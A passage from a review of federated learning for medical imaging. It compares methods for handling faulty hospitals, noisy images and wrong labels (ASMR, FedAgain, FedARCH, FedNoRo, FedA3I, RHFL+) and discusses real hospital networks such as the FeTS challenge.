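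Here $N(p)$ is the set of all clients except $p$. The server does not need the number of faulty clients in advance, whereas rules like Krum require it.

Konstantin and colleagues tested ASMR on 100,000 small images of colorectal tissue, divided evenly among ten clients. Three clients trained on images with simulated blood cells and grease spots. Without a defence, this damage reduced the shared model's accuracy by 50% to 60%. In a second test, four clients each had a 75% chance of malfunctioning in any round, so the number of faulty clients varied around an average of three.

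The researchers compared ASMR with three other methods. Multi-Krum works like Krum but keeps several updates instead of one. DnC (Divide-and-Conquer) finds the main direction in which updates differ and removes those furthest along it. Multi-Krum and DnC each removed exactly three clients per round. CFL, a clustering method, groups clients with similar updates. The table shows the percentage of faulty clients caught, the percentage of sound clients wrongly excluded, and the model's accuracy.

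| Method | Three faulty: caught / wrongly excluded | Accuracy | Varying number: caught / wrongly excluded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASMR | 100 / 0 | 93.1 | 100 / 0 | 93.4 |
| Clustering | 100 / 0 | 92.9 | 100 / 0.5 | 93.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 100 / 0 | 93.1 | 83.3 / 7.1 | 62.1 |
| DnC | 90.8 / 3.9 | 80.0 | 77.1 / 7.8 | 77.2 |

All four clients malfunction together in 32% of rounds, so a rule that removes three clients lets at least one faulty client through in those rounds. Clustering handled damaged images as well as ASMR, but ASMR did better when the faults were mixed, with some clients training on damaged images and others sending noisy or reversed weights. When the number of these faults varied, accuracy was 90.1% with ASMR and 46.0% with clustering.

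Unlike many studies, this one measured wrongful exclusion, but only for ordinary clients. Each sound client had a random portion of the same collection, which came from just 86 slides. Konstantin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on more varied data are still needed.

An unusual hospital would be at risk because there is always a largest gap, even when no client is faulty. Suppose hospitals A, B and C are at a distance of 0.10 from one another, and hospital D, which has a different scanner, is 0.15 from each of them. In some rounds, a faulty client F also takes part and is 0.50 from everyone else.

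| Round | Outlier factor of A, B and C | D | F | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.93 | 1.29 | absent | D |
| F takes part | 0.83 | 0.96 | 2.29 | F |

D is excluded only in the round without faults. The published tests were very unlikely to reveal this, because at least three clients were faulty in every round of the first test, and only 0.4% of rounds in the second were fault-free. Requiring a minimum gap size would protect D, but someone would have to choose that size, and ASMR's main attraction is that it has no settings. The method also has no proven bound on the remaining error.

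### Giving doubtful clients less weight

FedAgain, the method of Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues, keeps every client but gives some of them less influence. Before training, each client measures the shared model's average error on its own validation images, $E_k$. After training, the server measures how far the client's weights have moved from the shared ones, $D_k$. The client's trust score and the new shared weights are

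$$T_k = \frac{1}{E_k D_k + \epsilon}, \qquad w_{new} = \frac{\sum_k T_k w_k}{\sum_k T_k}$$

where $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. In the paper's example, one client has an error of 0.25 and a movement of 0.8, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.2 and 0.3, so the first client counts about 1.5 times as much as the second.

The main experiments used images of kidney stones that surgeons had already removed. Ten simulated clients trained a model to identify the type of stone, and the researchers tested it on clean images. The table shows accuracy averaged over seven sets of images. Bulyan is a robust rule that selects updates much as Krum does, then trims extreme values.

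| Faulty clients | FedAvg | Coordinate-wise median | Bulyan | FedAgain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, severity 4 of 5 | 69.6 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 72.7 |
| 40%, severity 5 of 5 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 64.6 | 72.9 |

FedAgain did better than plain averaging but worse than the median, a much older and simpler method. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues defend FedAgain by saying that the median requires knowing the number of faulty clients in advance, but the coordinate-wise median does not. They also describe the faults inconsistently. The general setup describes degraded training images, whereas the account of this test describes corrupted updates, so the losses may not be due to image noise alone.

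Both parts of the trust score lower the weight given to an unusual hospital, because the shared model makes more errors on its images and the model's parameters have to change more to fit them. If both quantities are twice as high as at nine other hospitals, the unusual hospital gets a quarter of the weight that each of the others gets, and its share of the total falls from 10% to 2.7%. The shared model then learns little from its images, so the error on them may stay high in later rounds. The earlier paper on the autoencoder version describes a high $E_k$ as a sign that a client's data differ from the rest.

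In a test where each client specialised in a few types of stone and 30% of clients were faulty, accuracy was 75.0% with FedAgain and 75.3% with FedAvg, but FedAgain's results varied less between image sets. The study does not report how much weight each non-faulty client lost, so it did not measure wrongful down-weighting.

The formula can also give a failed client the most influence. Suppose a hospital's training program stops without an error message and returns the shared weights unchanged. $D_k$ is then zero and the trust score is 1,000, compared with about 5 for a working client whose product is 0.2. If nine working clients each scored about 5, the failed one would have 96% of the influence and the model would barely change. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues give no convergence proof that would rule this out.

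### A gap of 61 percentage points

*Enhancing privacy-preserving brain tumor classification with adaptive reputation-aware federated learning* (Ghanta et al., 2025) reports a much larger benefit from down-weighting. With strong noise at half the clients, the paper's method, FedARCH, classified 94% of brain MRI scans correctly, compared with 33% for standard federated learning, which is not far above guessing in a task with four classes.

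In FedARCH, each client tests the previous client's model on validation images. The server turns the scores into reputations, which determine how much each client's weights count. Two settings control how quickly a reputation responds to new results and how quickly old results fade. Ghanta and colleagues argue against rejecting weak hospitals outright, because a federation with few members would become biased towards the remaining hospitals.

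The paper gives the noise levels as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 without a unit. If these are standard deviations on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common convention, the highest level would push more than half of all mid-grey pixels beyond pure black or pure white. The noise in the dental study was about 0.1 on the same scale. A radiographer would immediately notice a scan with the highest level of noise and repeat it, so a simple quality check at the hospital would probably catch this fault before training began.

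The clean clients also had plenty of data. The researchers divided 5,712 training images from one public collection among ten clients. If the split was even, the five clean clients held 2,856 scans. The paper describes no deliberate differences between the clients' data, so these scans probably covered every class well. Under these conditions, a method can succeed simply by ignoring the five noisy clients.

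The only baseline in the noise tests was standard federated learning, which gives noisy clients full weight. A model trained on the five clean clients alone would have shown how much of the 94% came from the reputation system. Comparison with a median or another robust aggregation rule would have shown whether a simpler defence does as well.

The gap was also smaller in most other conditions. Over 15 combinations of noise level and number of noisy clients, accuracy averaged 97.9% with FedARCH and 77.9% with the standard method. The standard method's results had a standard deviation of 25 points, but this spread mixes mild and severe conditions, so the confidence interval around the average does not show how much a repeated run would vary. The standard method scored better with encryption than without it, which suggests that runs varied noticeably, because encryption should leave the average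 almost unchanged.

In FedARCH, a hospital with an unusual scanner could lose reputation because its model does worse on the common validation images. The server notifies every client that scores below the average, so a hospital can look for a fault in its equipment or training. However, some clients are below average whenever scores differ, so hospitals with no fault will be notified too. Ghanta and colleagues did not test a hospital with an unusual scanner, and their formal analysis covers the system's security, not its accuracy.

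### Repairing damaged images

A client can also repair its images before training. Chang, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Noise Handling in Medical Imaging*, tested this on PathMNIST, a public collection of colorectal tissue images. They damaged half of each client's images by covering areas of different sizes or by deleting scattered pixels. The repair works as follows:

1. The ten clients jointly train a repair network with FedAvg.
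2. One part of the network estimates, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to a damaged area.
3. The rest separates the image into coarse structure and fine detail, and uses the surrounding tissue to fill in the damaged areas.
4. Each client replaces its damaged images with the repaired ones, and the federation trains a classifier on the result.

The researchers tried two versions of the repair network and compared them with keeping or deleting the damaged images.

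| Treatment of damaged images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 52.9% |
| Kept unchanged | 70.8% |
| Repaired, first version | 71.7% |
| Repaired, second version | 71.0% |

Repair improved accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points over doing nothing. With 7,180 test images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points from sampling alone, and the study reports no repeated runs. Accuracy differed much more between keeping and deleting the images. Part of this difference may come from shorter training, since a client with half as many images takes half as many steps in each pass through its data.

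Repair does not exclude any hospital, but it can alter what a hospital's images show. If the network misclassifies a rare growth as damage, it may replace it with ordinary tissue while the label still names the disease. Chang and colleagues did not report how often the network altered undamaged areas. They used only artificial holes, which have clearer borders than a blurred or badly stained region, and did not prove that the repair preserves diagnostic information.

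Li, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, also found that degraded images can be worth keeping. At 15 of 20 clients, they blurred every image or changed its contrast. On PathMNIST, this lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 87.7% to 54.8%. Their method, FedNS, divides clients into two groups by the size of their gradients in the first round and gives less weight to the group it classifies as noisy. On everyday photographs, they varied that weight while keeping the weight of clean clients at 2.

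| Weight of noisy clients | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (excluded) | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| 0.3 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| 1 | 84.3% | 81.3% |

Excluding the noisy clients was the worst choice, probably because it left only five clients to learn from. Even blurred images contain some information that a model can learn from. Accuracy also depended on how concentrated the damage was. When the same 15 clients had severe damage in only half of their images, accuracy on the photographs was 89.0%, compared with 90.1% for clean data.

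FedNS has a weakness similar to ASMR's, since it always divides the clients into two groups, even if all of them are sound. In its standard form, it does this only in the first round, so a hospital placed in the wrong group stays there, and a camera that breaks later goes unnoticed.

### Tests with real differences between hospitals

Several of these studies had data from different sources but did not use them to represent different hospitals. The dental X-rays came from six institutions, but Rubak and colleagues mixed them and divided them at random. The brain scan dataset combined three older collections. The kidney-stone images came from three cameras, but the researchers ran the experiments on each collection separately. In each case, a client with images from a single source could have represented a hospital whose data are unusual but sound.

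*Don't Reach for the Stars* retested ASMR on clients whose data differed naturally. The five clients were real hospitals, two of which had prepared their tissue-slide images differently from the other three. The task was to decide whether an image contained a tumour, and guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With one to four faulty clients, accuracy with ASMR was between 50% and 62%, far below its results on the evenly divided slides.

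The paper gives no exclusion rates for ASMR, so these figures cannot show how often it wrongly excluded a hospital. FedAvg did about as badly, so much of the difficulty may come from differences between hospitals rather than from the filter. The faults were also random or corrupted weights, not damaged images. According to the paper, distances between weights are a poor guide because two models can have very different weights and still make similar predictions.

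In the paper's own method, each hospital tests the others' models on local images and chooses which to use. This method reached 81% to 95%. Part of its advantage may come from giving every hospital its own model. A hospital with unusual patients doesn't have to accept the majority's choice, but the federation no longer produces a single shared model.

### Noise in training and noise in use

The experiments with ASMR, FedAgain, FedARCH and image repair added noise to training images and measured accuracy on clean ones. *Leveraging Pre-trained Models for Robust Federated Learning for Kidney Stone Type Recognition* (2024) tests a federated model on artificially degraded images of stones to address noise encountered during use.

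The autoencoder study, *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders*, includes both kinds of noise. It gave six of its 20 clients degraded training images and tested the shared model on 16 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Compared with FedAvg, the trust weights raised average accuracy by less than 1% on every set of images. Precision, the share of flagged images that were damaged, improved by 14.5% on one set but fell by 2.9% on another.

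However, the model's task was to detect the damage, so the results show how well it recognizes a faulty camera, not how well it identifies a stone in a poor image. The study also lacks a comparison with a federation trained only on clean images, which would separate the effect of noise during training from the effect of noise during use.

The two kinds of noise can have opposite effects. *MedMNIST-C* found that training on simulated damage makes a model more robust to damaged images. Excluding a hospital whose old scanner produces dark images, for example, may raise accuracy on clean test images but make the model worse at that hospital. To detect this, researchers would have to train the model with and without that hospital's data, then test both versions on clean images and on images from the hospital's scanner.

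## Experiments with wrong labels and outlines

A high-quality scan can still mislead a model if the hospital has recorded the wrong diagnosis or outlined the tumour incorrectly. Most experiments on this problem start with correct labels and change some at random. A 2026 benchmark instead uses outlines on which real readers disagreed. In its tests, plain FedAvg does nearly as well as the methods designed for wrong labels.

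### How clinical labels go wrong

Two radiologists may disagree about whether a shadow is a nodule, or about where its edge lies. *FedA3I* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) divides errors in outlines into preference and randomness. Front-line clinicians tend to draw tumours too large to avoid missing any part, while less expert annotators may mark only the obvious core. Annotators who are tired or distracted also make random mistakes.

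Software makes other errors, such as when a program that searches radiology reports for keywords records pneumonia though the report rules it out. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists keyword filters, imperfect labelling models and annotators with little expertise among the sources of wrong labels.

Labels may also be incomplete. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) studies federations in which each site labels only some diseases. If a hospital never recorded emphysema, training treats all its emphysema patients as examples without the disease. Every hospital in such a federation has systematic errors in its labels, so there is no group with clean labels to compare the others with.

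Random labelling errors often leave the most likely answer unchanged. If 20% of melanomas, chosen at random, are labelled "benign", a model that learns these frequencies gives a typical melanoma an 80% probability of being melanoma, so its diagnosis is still correct. A network that trains for too long may memorise individual wrong labels, though. Systematic errors can change the most likely answer. If one hospital labels every melanoma of a certain subtype as benign, and it treats 60% of the federation's patients with that subtype, the model learns that the subtype is probably benign.

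The same applies to outlines. If three of five equally large hospitals draw every tumour 2 pixels too wide and the other two draw perfectly, 60% of the labels in the extra ring are "tumour", so the model includes the ring. The Dice score then falls to 0.90 for a round tumour with a radius of 20 pixels and to 0.68 for one with a radius of 5. If two hospitals draw too wide, two too narrow and one correctly, the errors cancel because the majority label is right at every pixel.

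### A benchmark with real disagreements

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) introduced FedSegNoiseBench, a set of six image collections with real errors in their outlines. In five collections, several readers had outlined the same images. The noisy label for each image is one randomly chosen reader's outline, and the clean label combines all the readers' outlines. In the sixth, a breast MRI collection, software drew the noisy outlines and experts drew the clean ones.

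The errors are of three types: misplaced edges, missing or extra structures, and confused classes, such as the wrong grade of cancer. The researchers divided each collection among three to five clients and tested four arrangements:

- All labels are clean.
- Half of each client's labels are noisy.
- Some clients have only noisy labels and the others only clean ones.
- All labels are noisy.

The researchers trained every model with a federated version of nnU-Net, a widely used program that adapts its network size and image processing to the data. Clients first pool summary statistics about their images so that they all train the same network. The researchers always measured the Dice score against clean outlines.

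| Images | Clients divided by | Main errors | FedAvg, clean labels | FedAvg, all noisy | Best method, all noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | Scanner maker | Edges, missing or extra | 0.564 | 0.495 | 0.505 (IOP-FL) |
| Retinal photographs | Source collection | Edges | 0.932 | 0.861 | 0.865 (IOP-FL) |
| Prostate tissue | Random division | All three types | 0.321 | 0.306 | 0.350 (FedCorr) |
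| Mouse tumours, CT | Animal | Edges, missing or extra | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.907 (FedSelect) |
| Tumour MRI | Reader | Edges, missing or extra | 0.812 | 0.748 | 0.776 (IOP-FL) |
| Breast MRI | Hospital | Missing or extra | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.693 (IOP-FL) |

Noisy labels at every client lowered FedAvg's score by 0.015 to 0.071. The prostate results are the least reliable because the pathologists disagreed so much that even the combined outlines are doubtful.

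The benchmark also suggests that concentrated errors do more harm than scattered ones. In the lung, mouse and tumour MRI collections, all five methods scored lower when some clients had only noisy labels than when half of every client's labels were noisy, even though the first arrangement had fewer noisy labels overall (29% to 48%). On lung scans, FedAvg scored 0.526 with 29% of labels noisy and concentrated in some clients, and 0.567 with 50% noisy and spread across all clients. A likely reason is that when every client has some clean labels, the model trains on correct outlines from every scanner. The result fits the bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues, under which concentrated errors do more harm when hospitals differ greatly. Bujotzek and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two arrangements because the amount of noise varied between collections.

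### No method wins consistently

The researchers compared FedAvg with four methods. FedSelect estimates how useful each training example is and trains on the most useful ones. IOP-FL gives each hospital its own version of the model, which combines local and shared information. FedCorr looks for noisy clients and replaces suspicious labels with the shared model's predictions. FedA3I gives more weight to hospitals whose outlines seem accurate. These are the average Dice scores over the six collections:

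| Method | All clean | Half noisy at each client | Some clients noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSelect | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.671 |
| IOP-FL | 0.713 | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.668 |
| FedAvg | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.676 | 0.658 |
| FedCorr | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.642 |
| FedA3I | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.647 | 0.636 |

FedSelect has the best average in three arrangements, but its lead over FedAvg is 0.015 with clean labels and 0.013 with noisy ones, so most of its advantage seems unrelated to wrong labels. Of the 24 combinations of collection and arrangement, IOP-FL was best or joint best in 11, FedSelect in six, FedAvg and FedCorr in five each, and FedA3I in none.

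Only IOP-FL had a significantly better Dice score than FedAvg, and it did so in all three noisy arrangements. The test measures how consistently a method improves individual cases, and with over 3,000 cases it can detect tiny differences. IOP-FL's average gain per case was 0.0003 in the arrangement with some noisy clients. FedSelect was significantly better at finding the right number of separate structures, which matters if a model is meant to count tumours.

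The comparison may slightly favour methods with many settings, because Bujotzek and colleagues chose the settings by average validation score and the published scores also come from validation images. FedSelect has five settings, while FedAvg has none. With its best settings, FedSelect left out a quarter of the training examples but no clients.

Their advice is to use FedSelect by default, but the recommendation changes with the type of error and its distribution:

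| Main error | Half noisy at each client | Some clients noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced edges | FedAvg | FedSelect | FedAvg |
| Missing or extra structures | IOP-FL | FedSelect | FedSelect |
| Confused classes | FedCorr | FedAvg | FedSelect |

The researchers call this guide a heuristic, and its last row is based only on the prostate images. Using it also requires knowing what kind of errors the federation's data contain and where they are. Each hospital could find out by having a second reader outline a sample of its scans.

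### Weighting hospitals by the quality of their outlines

FedA3I came last in the benchmark, although it was designed for exactly this problem. It works as follows:

1. The clients train a preliminary model with FedAvg. Early in training, a network tends to learn what most outlines have in common before it fits individual errors.
2. Each client compares this model's predictions with its own outlines in two bands, one just inside the outline and one just outside. If the model disagrees mostly in the inner band, the client probably draws too wide. If it disagrees mostly in the outer band, the client probably draws too narrow.
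3. The server divides the clients into a wide group and a narrow group with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits two bell-shaped clusters to the results.
4. For each client $i$, the server calculates the error strength $s_i$, which is the difference between its losses in the two bands. It then sets a quality weight, by default

$$\bar w_i = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s_{\max}-s_i}{\sum_{j}(s_{\max}-s_j)}$$

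where $s_{\max}$ and the sum refer to the client's own group.

5. The server averages the first layer of the network by amount of data and the last layer by quality, with a gradual change in between. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, which a network can learn even from poor outlines.

Each group has half the total quality weight, so that wide and narrow outlines cancel even if one kind is more common. Wu and colleagues tested FedA3I with 50 clients and artificial errors of both kinds. Its Dice score was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than FedAvg's on skin photographs and breast ultrasound. Changing the training loss sometimes helped as much. On skin images with mostly narrow outlines, adding the Dice score to the loss raised FedAvg's score from 0.639 to 0.735, compared with 0.727 for FedA3I with the original loss.

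The formula works badly in small federations. Suppose three hospitals draw outlines too wide, with error strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and two draw them too narrow, with strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. The weights are 0.375, 0.125 and 0 in the first group, and 0.5 and 0 in the second. The worst hospital in each group has no influence on the last layer, however small its errors are, and one hospital has half the total weight. If a group has only one member, the formula divides zero by zero. This always happens when three clients form two groups, as in two of the benchmark's six collections, so the software needs an extra rule. FedA3I did especially badly on one of these collections, the retinal photographs, where it scored 0.773 with noisy labels and FedAvg scored 0.861.

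### Finding noisy clients from their losses

*FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for handling wrong diagnoses that also sorts clients into two groups. Earlier methods looked for wrong labels by finding clients on whose data the shared model had a high average loss, but an unusual mix of patients can also raise the loss. In the example below, the model finds cancer harder to recognise than healthy tissue, and only the third hospital has wrong labels.

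| Hospital | Share of cancer cases | Loss, healthy | Loss, cancer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre, correct labels | 80% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| General hospital, correct labels | 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| General hospital, wrong labels | 10% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.68 |

The average makes the cancer centre look worst, but within each class only the hospital with wrong labels stands out. FedNoRo therefore has two stages. The first finds the noisy clients:

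1. The clients train a preliminary model, with a correction that stops common diagnoses from dominating.
2. Each client sends the server its average loss for each diagnosis. If it has no cases with some diagnosis, the server fills in the lowest loss of any client.
3. The server rescales the losses for each diagnosis to run from 0 to 1 and fits a two-cluster Gaussian mixture model. It treats the clients in the high-loss cluster as noisy.

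In the second stage, clean clients train as usual. Noisy clients gradually train less on their own labels and more to match the shared model's predictions. The server multiplies each noisy client's usual weight by $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the distance from that client's model to the nearest clean client's model, scaled so that the largest distance is 1. The most distant client thus keeps 37% of its usual weight.

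The original tests used 20 simulated clients. On brain CT slices with bleeding, where 30% of clients had wrong labels, the clustering identified exactly those clients in 98% of 10,000 repetitions. It never did so when it used average losses. Only the clustering varied between repetitions, not the training. With 40% of clients noisy and 50% to 70% of their labels wrong, the method's accuracy averaged over diagnoses was 68.9% late in training, compared with 56.8% for FedAvg and 60.5% for FedAvg with the correction for common diagnoses. In a test with milder noise, leaving out the noisy clients gave 68.1%. Keeping them at reduced weight barely changed this (68.2%), but also training them to match the shared model's predictions raised it to 70.1%.

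Later comparisons are less favourable to FedNoRo. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 100 clients on news articles and photographs of everyday objects. With random errors in up to 40% of a client's labels, FedNoRo found on average 70.8% of the photographs in each class, compared with 63.0% for FedAvg, but its precision was slightly lower. On the news articles, it did worse than FedAvg in three of four tests. A newer method by the same researchers did slightly better than FedNoRo on the photographs, but FedProx, which has no special treatment for wrong labels, did best overall on the articles.

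FedNoRo also needs enough clean clients. Amgain, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise*, argue that when most clients are noisy, the shared model is too inaccurate to guide them. Their alternative needs no clean clients. Each client uses a separate model, trained without labels, to find similar images, and trains its classifier to represent these images similarly. *One Round Is All You Need* drops FedNoRo's detection stage and uses only its second stage, because every site leaves some diseases unlabelled.

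### Learning from other hospitals' predictions

RHFL+ is a form of federated distillation in which clients can use different networks and count more if their labels seem reliable. Zhu and Kaggie (2025), in *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances*, rebuilt the method and tested it independently. One round has four steps:

1. Each client measures the shared method's loss function on its own labels. A low loss counts as a sign of good labels, and a large fall in the loss as a sign of efficient learning. The product of the two scores, reduced if the model's weights changed a lot, is the client's confidence.
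2. The clients send the server their confidence and their predictions on the proxy images.
3. Each client trains its model to match the weighted predictions of the others.
4. Each client trains on its own data again, replacing each label with a mixture of the label and its model's prediction. The prediction's share grows during training.

Every client has a minimum weight, so low confidence reduces a client's influence only moderately. With four clients and the published settings, a client half as confident as each of the other three has 20% of the total weight instead of 25%.

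The first tests used four clients and photographs in ten categories. The table shows average accuracy with 20% wrong labels, which were either random or always swapped in the same way.

| Method | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Models before collaboration | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| FedDF | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| RHFL+ without confidence weights | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| RHFL+ with a simpler confidence formula | 78.0% | 77.6% |
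| Full RHFL+ | 77.9% | 77.0% |

RHFL+ clearly helped, but its confidence weights contributed little here. The simpler formula, which ignores changes in the model's weights, matched or beat the full formula in three of four tests at the two noise levels.

On medical images the results were mixed. Zhu and Kaggie compared collaboration with training at each hospital alone, on three collections of breast images:

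- On ultrasound, RHFL+ did better with up to 40% wrong labels and worse at 50%. With two diagnoses and half the labels swapped at random, the labels contain no information, so the last result says little about the method.
- On tissue slides, it did better in most tests if the models started from scratch. If they had already trained on the hospitals' data, training alone was more accurate.
- On mammograms, the results were inconsistent, and a stronger network did not change this.

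The proxy images may explain part of this. They were handwritten digits for ultrasound and everyday photographs for the other two collections, so each hospital's model was trained on the other models' predictions for images unrelated to breast cancer. Zhu and Kaggie also reused most of the settings chosen for photographs, and they consider the lack of tuning a limitation.

### A rare disease or a wrong label

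Zhu and Kaggie treat wrong labels as a kind of class imbalance, because they change how common each diagnosis appears to be. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of them with a rare cancer, and mislabels 10% of the patients with the cancer and 10% of those without it. It then labels 98 healthy patients as having the cancer, along with 18 of the 20 who do have it. The cancer seems to affect 11.6% of patients instead of 2%, and only 16% of the cancer labels are right.

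A model trained on few such cancers will predict "healthy" for nearly all 116 patients. The loss is high for both the 98 wrong labels and the 18 right ones, so a method that discards high-loss labels may discard both. RHFL+ has a milder version of this problem. If a correct cancer label counts for 70% in the mixture and the model gives cancer a probability of 5%, the new label is only 71.5% cancer. The hospital's confidence score also falls, as it would for a wrong label. The reproduction did not test this directly, because it varied the share of wrong labels but not how rare the correctly labelled diseases were.

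The FedNoRo study provides indirect evidence from two medical collections with very unequal numbers of each diagnosis. Four earlier methods for wrong labels, including FedCorr and the predecessor of RHFL+, did worse than FedAvg. On skin images, when 40% of clients had noisy labels, that predecessor reached 44.0% accuracy and FedAvg reached 58.2%. Adding the correction for common diagnoses to FedCorr raised its accuracy from 41.1% to 59.2%.

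Comparing losses within each diagnosis, as FedNoRo does, corrects for a hospital having more cancer patients, but not for it having unusual ones. Wu and colleagues assume that a disease looks much the same at every hospital because imaging follows standard protocols. If a cancer centre treats a rare subtype that the model recognises poorly, its cancer loss will be high even though its labels are correct. A hospital that labels every case of a rare disease as a common one has no cases under the rare label, so the server fills in the lowest loss for that disease. The errors then affect only the loss for the common disease, where 20 wrong labels among 1,000 hardly change the average.

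The hospital can find out whether a label is correct by checking the patient's records or biopsy. In the example, a second reader would have to review the 116 scans labelled as cancer to separate the 18 real cancers from the 98 errors. That review would still miss the two cancers among the 884 patients labelled healthy.

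## What hospital networks, reviews and interviews report

A second check of scans from one real hospital network found many wrong tumour outlines. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition between models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. In 2022, the organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, and the institutions tested them on scans from 2,625 of their own patients. Research teams had already trained the models on a central collection of scans, so the institutions did only the testing.

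### Errors in the reference outlines

After the challenge, 16 institutions could share test scans with the organisers. One organiser checked the outlines for all 1,201 patients and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), with a median of five per institution. Some outlines were empty, extremely noisy or badly drawn. Other cases were duplicates, or had scans that software had misaligned or stripped of the skull incorrectly. In 43 cases, someone had marked blood as growing tumour, probably because both look bright.

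These errors remained after earlier checks. Two senior neuroradiologists had approved the outlines in one part of the collection. In the other part, specialists at each hospital had corrected outlines drawn by software, and the results had been checked in an earlier study. Because these hospitals all started from the same software, they may have made similar errors that averaging would not cancel out.

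Excluding the 125 cases did not significantly change the competition's results. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the training scans contained the same kinds of error. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour will get a high Dice score on a test outline with the same mistake. A federation that tests its model only against its own labels could therefore miss a systematic error.

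The fifth of scans whose outlines least matched a strong model's predictions, measured by Dice score, contained 54.4% of the errors. A reviewer who rechecked these scans, about 240 in all, would find 68 errors and miss the other 57. The other 172 scans in this group had no major error, so a program that discarded all 240 would lose more than two sound scans for every faulty one. Some of the sound scans may show unusual tumours that the model outlines poorly.

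### Hospitals that could not run every model

Five of the 32 institutions completed only some of the tests, and the organisers left four institutions out of the official ranking because too many results were missing. The results were missing because models from an earlier competition, which the organisers had repackaged, did not work with some hospitals' graphics processors. New entries built on the organisers' recommended software package ran at every site.

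The organisers tried the system at a few sites and then tested a reference model at each of the others, but setup still took several weeks. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the usual format for packaging such programs, so the organisers converted the entries to another format. They solved most problems through log files, emails and video calls, and slow communication delayed them more than computing did. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a reference computer with one graphics processor.

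Five out of 32 is 16%, which is within the range of dropout rates that simulations use. But simulated clients usually miss rounds at random, whereas a hospital with an incompatible processor would miss every round until someone fixed the problem. Failures also disrupt testing less than training, because one hospital's failure during testing does not delay the others.

### Three networks that trained a model

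*Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* (Choudhury, Volmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of twelve hospitals in eight countries. The Personal Health Train sends a packaged training program to each hospital. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025) trained a model on scans held by the drug company Roche and two academic medical centres. In *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, Denissen, Laton and colleagues (2026) wrote their own software, FLightcase, and used it to connect centres in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague.

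| | Choudhury and colleagues | Hindawi and colleagues | Denissen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Task | Outline lung tumours on CT | Outline multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI | Predict a test of mental speed from MRI |
| Data | 2,078 patients | 512 cases | 3,276 scans |
| Server's rule | Waits for every site | Waits for every site | Averages two of the three sites |
| Number of outages | Not given | Not given | Not given in the main text |
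| Number of faulty scans or labels | Not given | Not given | Not given in the main text |

### Waiting for every hospital

In the Personal Health Train, averaging starts only when every hospital has sent its weights. A round took about 40 minutes of training at each hospital and one minute of averaging, so 64 rounds need at least 44 hours, plus the time to send models back and forth. The hospital with the slowest internet connection delayed the whole process considerably.

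Waiting for every hospital causes more frequent delays as a network grows. If each hospital is independently online for 99% of rounds, a network of three can complete 97% of its rounds without a delay, a network of 12 can complete 89%, and a network of 71 only 49%.

Choudhury and colleagues divided their hospitals into two groups, with one hospital in both. The group of seven completed 64 rounds and the group of six completed 26. Neither model improved significantly after round 26, but the paper does not report whether the smaller group stopped there because the researchers ended the run or because a hospital dropped out.

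Hindawi and colleagues ran 50 rounds, and all three sites took part in each one. They warn that downtime at one site can halt a round, but do not say how often this happened. When a network waits for every hospital, a round cannot finish until all of them have taken part, so every finished round shows full participation. An outage makes the run longer but leaves no gap in the training curves, and the paper does not give the length of the run.

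Their system kept only the weights from the last round. Longer training improved the model at some sites and made it worse at others, but the researchers could not return to an earlier version, so they fixed the number of rounds in advance.

Software at each site also checked image quality. It measured noise, looked for artefacts and cropped images, checked the resolution, and compared the brain's volume between two types of scan to detect major discrepancies. The paper does not report how many scans failed. The final model's Dice score was 0.80 at Roche and 0.71 and 0.66 at the medical centres. Hindawi and colleagues suggest that differences in scanners, imaging protocols or annotation standards may explain the gap. A second reading of some outlines, as in the FeTS challenge, would help to separate annotation errors from the effects of scanners and imaging protocols.

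### Leaving out one hospital in every round

FLightcase leaves out one hospital per round by design. The server chooses two of the three hospitals and averages their weights in proportion to their data. If each pair is equally likely, a hospital's average influence differs from its share of the scans:

| Hospital | Scans | Share of all scans | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 96 | 2.9% | 5.0% |
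| Greifswald | 756 | 23.1% | 37.5% |
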